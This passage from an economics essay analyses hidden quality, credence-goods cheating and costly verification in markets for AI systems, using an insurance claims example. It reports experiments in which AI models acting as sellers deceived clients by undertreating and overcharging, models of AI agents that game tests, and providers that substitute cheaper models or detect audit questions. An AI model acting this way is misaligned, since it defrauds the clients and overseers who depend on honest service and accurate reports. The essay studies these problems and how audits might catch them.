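| 0.026 to 0.084 | Both reliable or both basic | Yes |
| 0.084 to 0.756 | Both basic | Yes |
| Above 0.756 | Both basic | No |

When the reliable system costs between 0.084 and 0.756 to build, the market is in what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. Suppose it costs 0.3. A vendor that built it would see its profit fall from 0.5 to 0.23, so it does not build it. If it did, its rival would also lose 0.08, but customers would gain about 0.81, more than twice the two vendors' combined loss. The vendor cannot collect enough of that gain because most of its customers do not know they are getting it.

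At a fixed cost of 0.05, the outcome depends on what each vendor expects the other to do. A vendor would gain too little from being the only reliable one to justify the cost, but it would lose customers if it were the only basic one. Both vendors prefer that both stay basic, since they earn 0.5 each that way and only 0.45 if both are reliable. If something pushed both into building reliable systems, though, neither would want to switch back alone.

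Everyone in this model buys from one of the two vendors and cannot use a clerk instead, so the model cannot show whether firms automate too much or too little. It explains why the systems they buy may be less reliable than they could be.

### What policy can do in the model

Zhang and colleagues compare three policies, and the same numbers show how strong each would have to be before anyone would build a system with a fixed cost of 0.3.

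Better certification, through common tests, clearer reports and public evaluations, would help more buyers recognise reliability, or make certificates easier to understand or cheaper. In the example, the share of buyers who need no certificate would have to rise from 20% to about 54% before one vendor built the reliable system. Zhang and colleagues warn that requiring information to be published may achieve little if few buyers can use it.

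A minimum standard that bans the basic system doesn't depend on buyers. Compared with a market of two basic vendors, it changes total welfare by *v* − *ℓ* − *c* − 2*F*, which is 0.9 here. A single reliable vendor would add only about 0.45, because nearly half the customers would stay with its basic rival. But a standard also covers people who have little use for reliability. If avoiding errors is worth only 0.6 to users, as it might be for rough drafts, the standard lowers welfare by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards for particular uses, such as medicine or legal compliance. Each vendor earns 0.5 − *F* under the standard, so if *F* is above 0.5, both lose money and at least one will probably leave.

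Liability makes the basic system more expensive to sell, because its vendor has to pay for some of the harm it causes. This always makes it harder for both vendors to stay basic and easier for both to be reliable, even if buyers understand nothing. If a basic vendor had to pay about 0.68 per user for its extra errors, roughly a third of the harm they cause users, one vendor would build the reliable system, and at 0.75 both would. Zhang and colleagues also warn that vendors may hold back useful products or make their systems refuse too many requests, that new firms may find it harder to enter, and that courts may be unable to tell a vendor's error from a user's misuse. They suggest reducing the liability of vendors that pass an audit, which would combine liability with certification.

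These results depend on how little the buyers in the model learn. Those who do not understand the certificate infer nothing from a vendor having one, or from the price, although the reliable system would sell for 1.39 and the basic one for 0.91. The starting share *λ*₀ is also fixed, whereas real firms can hire experts or run trials. A large insurer that grades 600 claims belongs to the group that recognises reliability, and if such insurers place most of the orders, vendors have more reason to be reliable than a count of firms would suggest. Small insurers that buy the same system would then benefit without testing it.

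Technical progress can also make the trap matter less. Suppose basic systems improve until the remaining difference in reliability is worth 1 to users instead of 2. In the example, the highest cost at which a reliable system is worth building for society then falls from 0.76 to about 0.22. Vendors still would not build a reliable system costing 0.3, but this would no longer be a loss to society because the system would not be worth its cost.

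### Reputation

Both models cover a single round of trading, so no vendor can lose a customer later for selling a bad product today. Akerlof separately writes that a brand name gives customers a way to retaliate against bad quality, because they can stop buying the brand. He also observes that chain restaurants in the United States are mostly on highways between cities, where few customers know the local alternatives.

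Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, examine how reputation could motivate firms to check AI answers. In their model, firms buy answers from a large model and can check them before reselling them. Customers cannot see how much checking a firm does, but they leave for good after the first wrong answer. A firm that doesn't care about future sales does no checking. Other firms check only if the price includes enough profit to make keeping the customer worth the effort.

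In an example from Iyidogan and Ozkes, an answer from the large model costs 0.05 and is wrong 20% of the time. Spending another 0.125 on checking would cut the error rate to about 10%. By their formula, the firm also needs a profit of about 0.19 per answer, so the customer pays 0.36. Firms check more and charge more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from a wrong answer. Iyidogan and Ozkes expect this in law and medicine.

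But their customers notice every wrong answer. If customers noticed only one in ten, by the same reasoning the required profit would be about 0.78, and if they noticed none, no profit would be enough. Reputation may therefore stop a claims vendor from wrongly refusing claims, because refused customers complain, but it may do much less to prevent wrongful payments, which nobody reports. The prediction for law is doubtful for the same reason, at least for advice like the opinion on the policy exclusion.

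### Does the AI market look like this?

A few well-known companies make the leading models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the four largest firms' share of the market for running language models fell from about 95% in early 2023 to 81% in early 2026. Firms of that size have a lot to lose from a bad reputation. But Akerlof warned that the institutions that protect buyers from hidden quality can also concentrate power.

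Buyers pay more for some models than for others. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Open models, which any company may download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet in December 2025 open models handled only about a quarter of the text processed through OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that many users will pay extra for quality, capabilities or stability.

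Products in this market sell at different prices rather than at one average price, but it is less clear what buyers get for paying more. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences between models, or that buyers may value a familiar brand, privacy or customer support. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, who can check much of what they get more easily than an insurer can.

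A model maker's reputation has to carry over from one model to the next, because popular models are replaced quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on the market in February. Few firms compare models closely. More than half of the Azure customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one. Azure's limited choice of models at the time, mainly OpenAI's, may partly explain this.

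Hidden differences in quality are easier to find among companies that run other firms' models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 such companies on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 a year later. Several may offer the same open model under the same name, but their versions can differ, for instance if some compress it to save computing power. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts and found that one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the host.

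The median correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05, but more expensive hosts were faster in all 21 comparisons. This is roughly what we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' model, since customers notice speed at once but notice accuracy only if they test for it. The weak correlation also means that buyers who ignore price when judging reliability, as they do in that model, are not making a mistake in this part of the market.

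The good hosts had not left, however. Every host scored 100% on simple classification tasks, and a buyer who picked the cheapest host that had tested well typically paid half the price of the most expensive one. Buyers need to repeat such tests, because the best choice changed within 43 days for several combinations of model and task. This was mostly because hosts became unavailable, recovered or left, and occasionally because accuracy fell, while list prices rarely changed.

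Unofficial resellers are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some services claiming to offer well-known closed models supplied different ones. Here too, a higher price did not indicate that the model was genuine. Three resellers seemed to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, but its accuracy on sensitive subjects was roughly 47% lower than through Google. The study suggests that the resellers may have cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

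An insurer can avoid such resellers by buying from an established vendor. But even if that vendor uses a famous model, the insurer is also paying for the vendor's instructions to the model, its document search and its checks on the answers. The insurer cannot judge the quality of these by the model maker's reputation.

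## What can a vendor do who knows more than the client?

In Akerlof's market, sellers know more about their product than buyers do, but buyers know what they want. The travel insurer may not know whether a cheap system could settle its claims or whether it needs a larger model with people checking the doubtful cases. It will probably ask the vendor, who sells both, much as a car owner asks a mechanic what needs fixing. Darby and Karni analysed such markets in 1973, and much later work builds on the model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer published in 2006.

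### Three ways to cheat

A dishonest expert can cheat a client in three ways:

- Overtreatment means selling more than the client needs, such as a new engine for a car that only lacks oil. An AI vendor overtreats if it sells the insurer a team of AI agents to sort claims that a simple rule could sort.
- Undertreatment means selling something too weak to solve the problem, such as a small, cheap model for claims that need a large one.
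- Overcharging means billing for something better than the seller supplied. A vendor overcharges if it bills for a leading model and runs a cheaper one.

Overtreatment and undertreatment waste resources, whereas overcharging only moves money from the client to the seller. Clients who fear being overcharged may stop buying, however. A seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, because billing for an expensive part without fitting it costs less than fitting it. Overtreatment is therefore mainly a danger when clients can see what they get, since the seller can't then bill for something else.

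Clients who know more seem to be better protected. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

### Two safeguards

In the 2006 model, either liability or verifiability can make the market work. Liability means the expert has to solve the client's problem. Verifiability means the client can see and prove what the expert supplied, so the expert cannot bill for anything else. Car owners who ask the mechanic for the old part are trying to get some verifiability.

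Suppose a vendor offers a basic system, which costs it $20,000 a year to run, and a full system, which costs $60,000. The basic system can handle only simple claims. Half of all insurers have only simple claims, and the vendor can tell which ones by looking at their files. A system that can do the job is worth $100,000 a year to an insurer, and one that can't is worth nothing.

With liability alone, the vendor supplies the cheapest system that works and bills for the full system whichever one it supplies. Insurers expect this, so they consider only the higher price. Some pay for more than they get, but all get a system that works, and none runs a bigger system than it needs.

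With verifiability alone, the vendor must bill for what it supplies, but it can still recommend the wrong system. It will recommend whichever system has the larger margin, so an insurer that knows the vendor's costs can predict the advice from the price list.

| Price of basic / full | Margin on basic / full | What the vendor recommends | Insurer's average gain | Vendor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
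| $60,000 / $80,000 | $40,000 / $20,000 | Always basic | −$10,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 / $90,000 | $20,000 / $30,000 | Always full | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $50,000 / $90,000 | $30,000 / $30,000 | Whichever the insurer needs | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Only the last price list gives the vendor no reason to lie, and the model assumes that experts tell the truth when lying earns them nothing. Honest advice also creates more total value ($60,000, against $30,000 or $40,000), so a vendor with equal margins can offer insurers a better deal without earning less than it would by always selling the full system. Competition therefore leads vendors to set equal margins and drives those margins to zero. A vendor without rivals would also choose equal margins, but would set them high enough to keep the whole $60,000.

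The argument also requires that all clients value a solution equally and are equally likely to need the expensive one, and that a client who asks for a diagnosis must then buy from the same expert. Equal margins work only if clients also know what each remedy costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. An insurer is unlikely to know what a vendor spends on running its models.

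*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a model by Hilger in which some sellers are better at the simple remedy and others at the expensive one, and clients cannot tell them apart. Honest sellers of the two types would have to post different prices, but then one type could gain by copying the other's price list and giving dishonest advice. Posting the prices an honest seller would post therefore no longer guarantees honest advice.

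### How people behaved in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested the theory on 936 students in an experiment published in 2011. In each group of eight, four students played sellers and four played clients for 16 rounds. The remedies cost the seller 2 and 6 points, a solved problem was worth 10, and half of the clients needed the expensive remedy. These numbers match the example above if one point stands for $10,000. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

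The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on and off in all 16 combinations. With competition, clients could choose among four sellers; without it, they were assigned one at random. With reputation, clients could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The table shows seven of these combinations. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

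| Conditions | Clients who bought | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Reputation only | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition only | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% | Impossible | 70% |

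Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability on its own had almost no effect. Sellers set equal margins in only about 4% of cases. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8 points, the same as in the first row of the earlier table. At these prices the seller earns twice as much on the cheap remedy, but the prices look fair because they would split the gains equally if the seller were honest.

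Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more clients, but without liability, sellers still undertreated many of them. Reputation reduced overcharging and increased trade when there was no other safeguard, but its effect on efficiency was too small to distinguish from chance.

Clients not protected by liability earned about 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. They learned this slowly. After being undertreated, they bought again in the next round 32% of the time, compared with 57% after a satisfactory purchase. A client with a simple problem was satisfied with the cheap remedy and learned nothing about how the seller would treat a serious one. Similarly, an insurer that starts with its simplest claims may be pleased with a system that is too weak for the rest.

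Even with no safeguard, 27% of sellers supplied the right remedy in every round. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later work in which fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved like the self-interested experts of the standard theory. This may explain why verifiability had so little effect, since equal margins remove the financial motive to cheat but do not stop a seller who resents the client's gain.

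### Evidence from real markets

Field studies in the same review found plenty of cheating. In one, 50 of 180 Swiss dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none. In another, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance.

Sellers cheat more when somebody else is paying. Taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, compared with 20% of other passengers. Computer repair shops in Austria charged over 80% more when they heard that insurance would cover the bill. A manager who buys AI with the company's money may be overcharged in the same way, although neither study looked at software.

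The evidence on competition is mixed. German garages with more competitors nearby cheated less, but Swiss dentists with more competitors nearby did not. In an American study, garages charged a customer who might come back about 37% less for the diagnosis than one who was leaving town, but their repairs were no more honest. They seem to have competed on the price of the diagnosis, which the customer could judge.

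Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that liability works under more conditions than verifiability, but may work better in theory than in practice. A treatment can fail even when the doctor chose correctly, and a repaired car can break down weeks later for another reason. Clients who know that the seller will pay may also take less care. The same problems affect warranties on AI systems.

### When AI plays the expert or the client

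*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeated the experiment with people and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Sellers competed for clients in a single round. When AI played both sides, every client bought if the sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. AI sellers asked for too much, and AI clients did not trust them.

Human clients were less wary, but they trusted people more than AI. Without safeguards, 66% were willing to buy from a human seller and 44% to 50% from an AI instructed to maximise its owner's earnings. Their caution was justified, because the AI always supplied the cheap remedy and charged the higher price, while only about 30% of human sellers planned to cheat even one client. Under liability, people bought from AI sellers as often as from human ones but earned less. Four AI sellers together earned 12.4 points and their clients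 7.6, while four human sellers earned 5.2 and their clients 10.1.

In one version, the AI first saw 300 choices made by human clients. Under verifiability, it then set equal margins, and as many people bought from it as from human sellers. But it gave all of them the cheap remedy, even though honest treatment would have cost it nothing. Equal margins are therefore poor evidence that an AI seller is honest.

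Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. When sellers could also choose the AI's goal, the most popular choices were to maximise the total gain of both sides and to maximise the seller's own earnings. When clients could see the goal, sellers who had chosen total gain won customers from those who had chosen their own earnings, and the market became very efficient even without liability. This improvement disappeared when clients could not see the goal. Clients in the experiment could rely on the stated goal, but a real vendor might publish one set of instructions and use another.

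In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, as both sellers and clients, and let some of the markets run for 16 rounds. Prices soon fell and most AI clients started to buy. But sellers instructed to be selfish, or given no particular goal, planned to undertreat between 87% and 100% of the clients who needed the expensive remedy. The clients kept returning because they looked at prices and ignored what the margins implied.

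Verifiability could even make matters worse. When sellers had no particular goal or reputation, efficiency was 47% if clients could not see what they got and 9% if they could. Sellers told to care about fairness or the total gain seldom undertreated anyone, and their markets reached 75% to 95% efficiency. But those told to care about the total gain lost money on average unless clients could verify what they got. Newer models may behave differently, and so may GPT-5.1 with other instructions. Still, a firm that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers should check that the agent considers more than price.

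### Does cheaper checking help the client?

AI could also help clients by giving them a cheap second opinion. In *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025), this helps the client up to a point, but a client who can check for free gains nothing.

Kim's model has one expert and one client. The expert has to solve the problem but can exaggerate it and charge for the expensive remedy. The client can pay to check the recommendation before accepting or refusing it, and a more accurate check costs more. Suppose a simple problem costs the expert $10,000 to solve and the solution is worth $30,000 to the client, while a serious problem costs $70,000 and the solution is worth $100,000. If 30% of problems are serious, solving a problem is worth $51,000 on average, so a client with no other information would not pay $70,000 or more.

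If checking is impossible, the client has to keep the expert honest by refusing expensive offers. An expert who charges the full value of each remedy earns $20,000 from an honest simple job and would earn $90,000 by passing it off as a serious one. Lying stops being profitable only if the client refuses at least seven out of nine expensive offers. Most serious problems then go unsolved. The client gains nothing even from the problems that are solved, because the price equals the full value of the remedy.

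If checking is free, the expert can no longer get away with lying, and every problem gets solved. But the expert can still charge the full value, so the client again gains nothing.

The client and the expert both do better when checking has a moderate cost than when it is impossible. The client will pay for a check only if it can still gain from buying the expensive remedy, so the expert cuts that remedy's price to avoid losing the sale. The expert still has to cheat now and then, because a client who was certain of getting honest advice would stop checking.

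Kim concludes that AI tools help clients by making checking affordable, but that policy should not try to make it free. This warning depends on there being only one expert. If several vendors compete for the insurer's business, they may have to leave the insurer some of the gain even when checking is free.

### Is it the model on the bill?

Overcharging is easier to investigate than bad advice because it involves a question of fact, namely which model produced the answers. Customers who reach a model over the internet usually see only the text it produces. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a provider could secretly use a different model from the one it advertises. The provider could run a compressed version, send some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and use the advertised model for those.

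*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder for providers to spot. The auditor asks ordinary questions, each only once, and so looks like any other customer.

Honest providers also make auditing difficult, because they choose different settings for how random or repetitive the answers may be and add their own instructions, usually without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (2026) handles this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Honest settings shift all the answers together, so the test can allow for that shift and look for answers that still stand out. An audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes of computing, and costs less than 16 cents in fees. The auditor scores the answers on its own machine and presumably needs a copy of the advertised model, which would rule out most closed models.

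The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time for each of 26 honest services with ordinary settings. When a provider swapped the model on 10% of requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. If one provider in twenty cheated this way, about two-thirds of all alarms at those two rates would concern honest providers, so a customer should investigate further before accusing anyone.

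The clearest signs of actual cheating still come from the unofficial resellers studied in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The paper looked for false claims about which model was being sold by comparing characteristic patterns in the resellers' answers with those of the official services. Independent websites now offer to test for such substitutions.

These audits have limited use for the insurer. Its vendor's instructions and documents change the model's answers, so the insurer cannot easily compare them with the bare model's answers. The vendor is better placed to audit its supplier. Even a perfect audit would provide only verifiability. It would confirm which model the vendor runs, but the vendor could still have recommended one that is too weak. Verifiability did little good in the 2011 experiment.

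### Where the comparison with doctors and mechanics fails

Most AI vendors sell everyone the same product without diagnosing their needs, so the theory better fits consultants who study a firm's work and then sell it a system. It would also fit a provider that chooses a cheap or an expensive model for each question and charges accordingly.

In the theory, the car owner also notices undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run. Liability cannot protect an insurer from errors nobody finds, such as wrongful payments. The strong results for liability in the experiments therefore probably do not carry over to this kind of work.

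The theory also assumes that the expert's diagnosis is correct. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in experts' ability. But an AI vendor that does not know its own error rate can honestly recommend a system that is too weak, and equal margins do not prevent this.

Clients find it hard to tell an expert's honest mistake from a lie. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) describes an experiment in which experts sometimes received a false signal that a mild problem was serious. When the signal correctly showed a mild problem, about 60% of experts exaggerated it. Clients accepted about 80% of the high-priced offers without knowing whether each was a lie, an error or correct.

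Experts whose skill clients cannot see may also turn down tools that would help those clients. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports an experiment in which some sellers had a 75% chance of a correct diagnosis and others only 50%. Sellers could pay for an algorithm that raised this to as much as 90%, and they passed the fee on to clients. When clients could recognise sellers in later rounds, the better sellers bought the algorithm less often than the weaker ones. Many of those who declined apparently thought clients would take its use as a sign of low skill.

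An AI vendor would need the insurer's own graded claims to learn its system's error rate on them, so it may be unable to give good advice without the insurer's help.

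## If buyers know they cannot check, why would they automate too early?

In Akerlof's market, wary buyers pay little and buy little, so hidden quality by itself leads to too little automation. Wary firms can also wait until they know more. An account of premature automation therefore has to explain why a firm would not wait. The firm may believe an exaggerated claim about the AI's reliability, the AI's errors may harm other people rather than the firm, or its staff may have no reason to look for errors.

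### The value of waiting

Suppose a firm can replace a department with an AI system for $100,000, and cannot undo the change. The change will return $180,000 if the system works well and $40,000 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average return is $110,000, so going ahead today gains $10,000 on average.

Now suppose the firm will know in a year which of the two it would get. If it waits, it can go ahead only in the good case, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining $80,000. Discounted by 10% for the year, that is worth 0.5 × 80,000/1.1, or about $36,400. Making the change now is worthwhile, but waiting is worth more. The firm should also be willing to pay up to $26,400 today for a trial that would give it the answer in a year.

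This result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $36,400 |
| The firm can undo a failed change and recover $95,000 in today's money | $37,500 | $36,400 |
| The firm learns nothing during the year | $10,000 | $9,100 |
| A rival moves first and cuts the good return to $120,000 | $10,000 | $9,100 |
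| The same change will cost only $80,000 next year | $10,000 | $45,500 |

An insurer that replaces experienced claims clerks with AI can usually cancel the software licence within months, but it may never get the clerks back. If it keeps them for a year after buying the system, it gives up some savings but can still reverse the decision.

Fast progress is a reason to postpone anything irreversible, since next year's system will probably be cheaper or better. But the same will be true next year, so a firm that always waits for a better system will never automate. The travel insurer forgoes $350,000 in savings for each year it delays adopting a system that makes errors on 2% of its claims.

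Firms can also learn some things about an AI system only by using it. A firm as cautious as the one Gans describes would do better to start small, because it would spend little and still learn something.

Rivals can push a firm to adopt early or to wait. Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, cites Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) on firms that rush to gain a first-mover advantage, and Hoppe (2000) on firms that do better by letting another firm prove the technology. In the example, the firm should still wait unless the delay would cut the good return from $180,000 to below $122,000. A firm that moves early because waiting really would reduce the return that much has not automated prematurely.

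### The best of ten claims

Firms usually compare several vendors before they buy, and the comparison can mislead them even if every vendor is honest. Suppose ten vendors sell equally good systems that are right on 90% of cases, and each tests its own system on 225 cases. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so some vendors will measure 88% and others 92%. The highest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so a buyer who chooses the vendor with the best result will be promised about 93% and get 90%.

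Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The winner's curse can make a firm automate when it should not have automated at all. Suppose ten vendors of claims software all have a true error rate of 5%, above the travel insurer's limit of 3.75%. Each vendor tests its system on 475 claims. The best result will be about 3.5%, so the insurer will expect to save 50 cents a claim compared with using its clerks, but it will lose $2.50 a claim. It could avoid this by testing the winner again on new claims, because the luck that made it the winner won't carry over.

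Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing, by an amount that depends on how much the vendors really differ. If the vendors' true accuracy also varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about half of any vendor's lead over the average is luck. The best of the ten will claim about 94.4% accuracy but have about 92.2%. Choosing the highest claim still finds a better vendor than average, but the buyer should expect only about half of the claimed lead.

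Buyers can make this correction only for results they can see. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score, and vendors advertise high scores. Some vendors tested many versions privately and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

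To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper gives it as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain came from a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. On the usual scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of votes against the other model.

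Arena also objected that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a vendor exploits that margin when it publishes the higher of two scores. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the better point that the simulation mixed up two possible results of testing many versions. The vendor may find a version that is better, which helps buyers, or one that scored higher by luck.

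The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply had skipped the main issue, that vendors could choose their best score and hide the rest. People would also have learned from the hidden scores how good each vendor was at building models. Arena later promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

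If Arena's estimate is right, the bias on its leaderboard was small. It could be much larger in a vendor's brochure, where no new votes correct a lucky result and nobody outside the company knows how many tests it ran.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden versions a vendor could have tested before a published lead became indistinguishable from chance. They examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance even assuming the vendor had tested only one version. Hidden versions inflate the best score less when they are similar, because similar versions get the same questions wrong. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, testing 27 related versions inflated the best score about as much as testing between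 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

So a firm choosing between models ranked next to each other on such a leaderboard might as well choose at random. That does little harm if both models are good enough for the job, but the firm should not pay extra for the higher rank or treat it as evidence that the model can work unsupervised.

### When other people bear the cost

A firm can also over-deploy a system even when it knows the exact error rate. Suppose the insurer's system makes errors on 6% of claims and each error does $200 of harm, but the insurer bears only $40 of it. The other $160 falls on customers, who spend hours on appeals or go without money they urgently need. As before, a clerk's review costs $2 and catches two-thirds of the system's errors.

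| Who handles the claim | Handling and review | Undetected errors | Total cost to the insurer | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $6.00 | 1% | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| AI without review | $0.50 | 6% | $2.90 | $12.50 |
| AI with review | $2.50 | 2% | $3.30 | $6.50 |

The insurer does best by skipping the review, although that is the worst choice for everyone combined. It would pay for the review only if it bore at least $50 of the harm from each error.

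Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will spread through the economy because automation is getting cheaper faster than verification. In their simplest model, the cost of automating a task is

*i*/*K*,

where *i* is the difficulty of the task and *K* is the available computing power, including the knowledge that AI systems draw on. The cost of verifying the result is

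*wt*/*S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes for a mistake to show, and *S* is the checker's experience. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage, and verifies the result if that costs less than the most it is willing to spend on checking.

More computing power lowers the cost of automating every task but not the cost of verifying it. Suppose firms can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. If AI can cheaply do 40% of tasks, firms will use it unchecked on 20%. If computing power doubles, AI can cheaply do 80% of tasks, and firms will use it unchecked on 40%. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". Firms knowingly automate these tasks because they expect their own share of the losses to be smaller than the cost of checking.

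They give two further reasons why firms verify too little. Checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use, so the firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. People also learn to check by doing routine work, which automation takes away. In the model, halving the amount of practice eventually halves the stock of experience, which doubles the cost of verification if wages stay the same. An insurer that no longer trains clerks may find in ten years that nobody can review its system's decisions.

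As evidence for this last effect, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced people's work. These figures show that young people have lost opportunities to practise, but we can't tell from them how much worse future checkers will be.

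However, firms that ignore harm to others do not always verify too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that may divert computing power from useful work to a goal of their own, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more they divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and no firm accounts for its own contribution to that risk. Firms can pay for verification that makes agents divert less. But if all firms do so, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents have more reason to divert again. More verification therefore does not necessarily make people better off, though in this model it can if firms jointly fund it by installing less AI capacity.

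Pinter's result may not apply to insurance claims, because it concerns agents that misuse resources on purpose, while the insurer's system makes ordinary mistakes. In the insurer's case, the review's combined benefit to everyone clearly exceeds its cost.

### Can machines do the checking?

Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on verification staying expensive, which is partly a matter of definition. When a machine can do a check, such as running tests on code, they count it as ordinary automated work, so "verification" covers only the checks people still have to do. They also accept that some results are easy to check however hard they were to produce, such as mathematical proofs and predicted protein shapes.

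For everything else, firms could use one AI system to check another. In the model, the cost of this also falls towards zero as computing power grows. But Catalini and colleagues assume that the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks, so firms become more confident while their systems drift further from what people want. They represent this with a penalty that they assume, without measuring it, is much greater than 1.

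There is good evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer did so more often, and so did more accurate models, which suggests that progress will not remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models that grade written work with a cheaper kind of AI grader. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper grader's confident errors, possibly in part because the human graders who set the standard followed unwritten conventions or disagreed with each other.

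Agreement among several AI checkers is weaker evidence than it looks. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), eight of ten AI judges prefer the same answer, but three of the eight share a blind spot. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors tend to coincide, though none of the fixed rules tested worked best in every case.

But a checker with some of the same blind spots can still be useful. Suppose the insurer adds an AI checker for 10 cents a claim, and ignore the cost of false alarms and corrections. If the checker catches two-thirds of the system's errors, the error rate falls from 6% to 2% and the total cost to everyone is $4.60 a claim. If it catches one-third, the rate falls to 4% and the total cost is $8.60, which is much less than the unchecked system's $12.50 but more than a clerk's $8.00. The danger is that the insurer expects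 the first result and gets the second. Adding more checkers would help less than the insurer might hope. Three independent checkers that each miss a third of errors would together miss one in 27, but three with identical blind spots would still miss a third.

Machine checking also adds to the cost. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of AI programming agents, having the agent check itself at every step raised the total cost to between 3.0 and 3.9 times the unchecked cost, while using a small separate model as the checker raised it to between 2.1 and 2.3 times. If the same held for claims, the insurer's 50-cent system would cost at most $1.95 with self-checking, compared with $2.50 with a clerk's review. AI checking can therefore be cheaper than human checking, but these cost figures don't show whether it catches as many errors.

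AI can also reduce the work of human checking by showing people where to look. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as screening names against a list and reconciling accounts. When the models gave only answers, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of them and had to check everything. When the models also had to cite their sources and state how confident they were, reviewers needed to check only 49% of the output. In 17 of 20 set-ups, this kept the remaining errors within a 1% limit.

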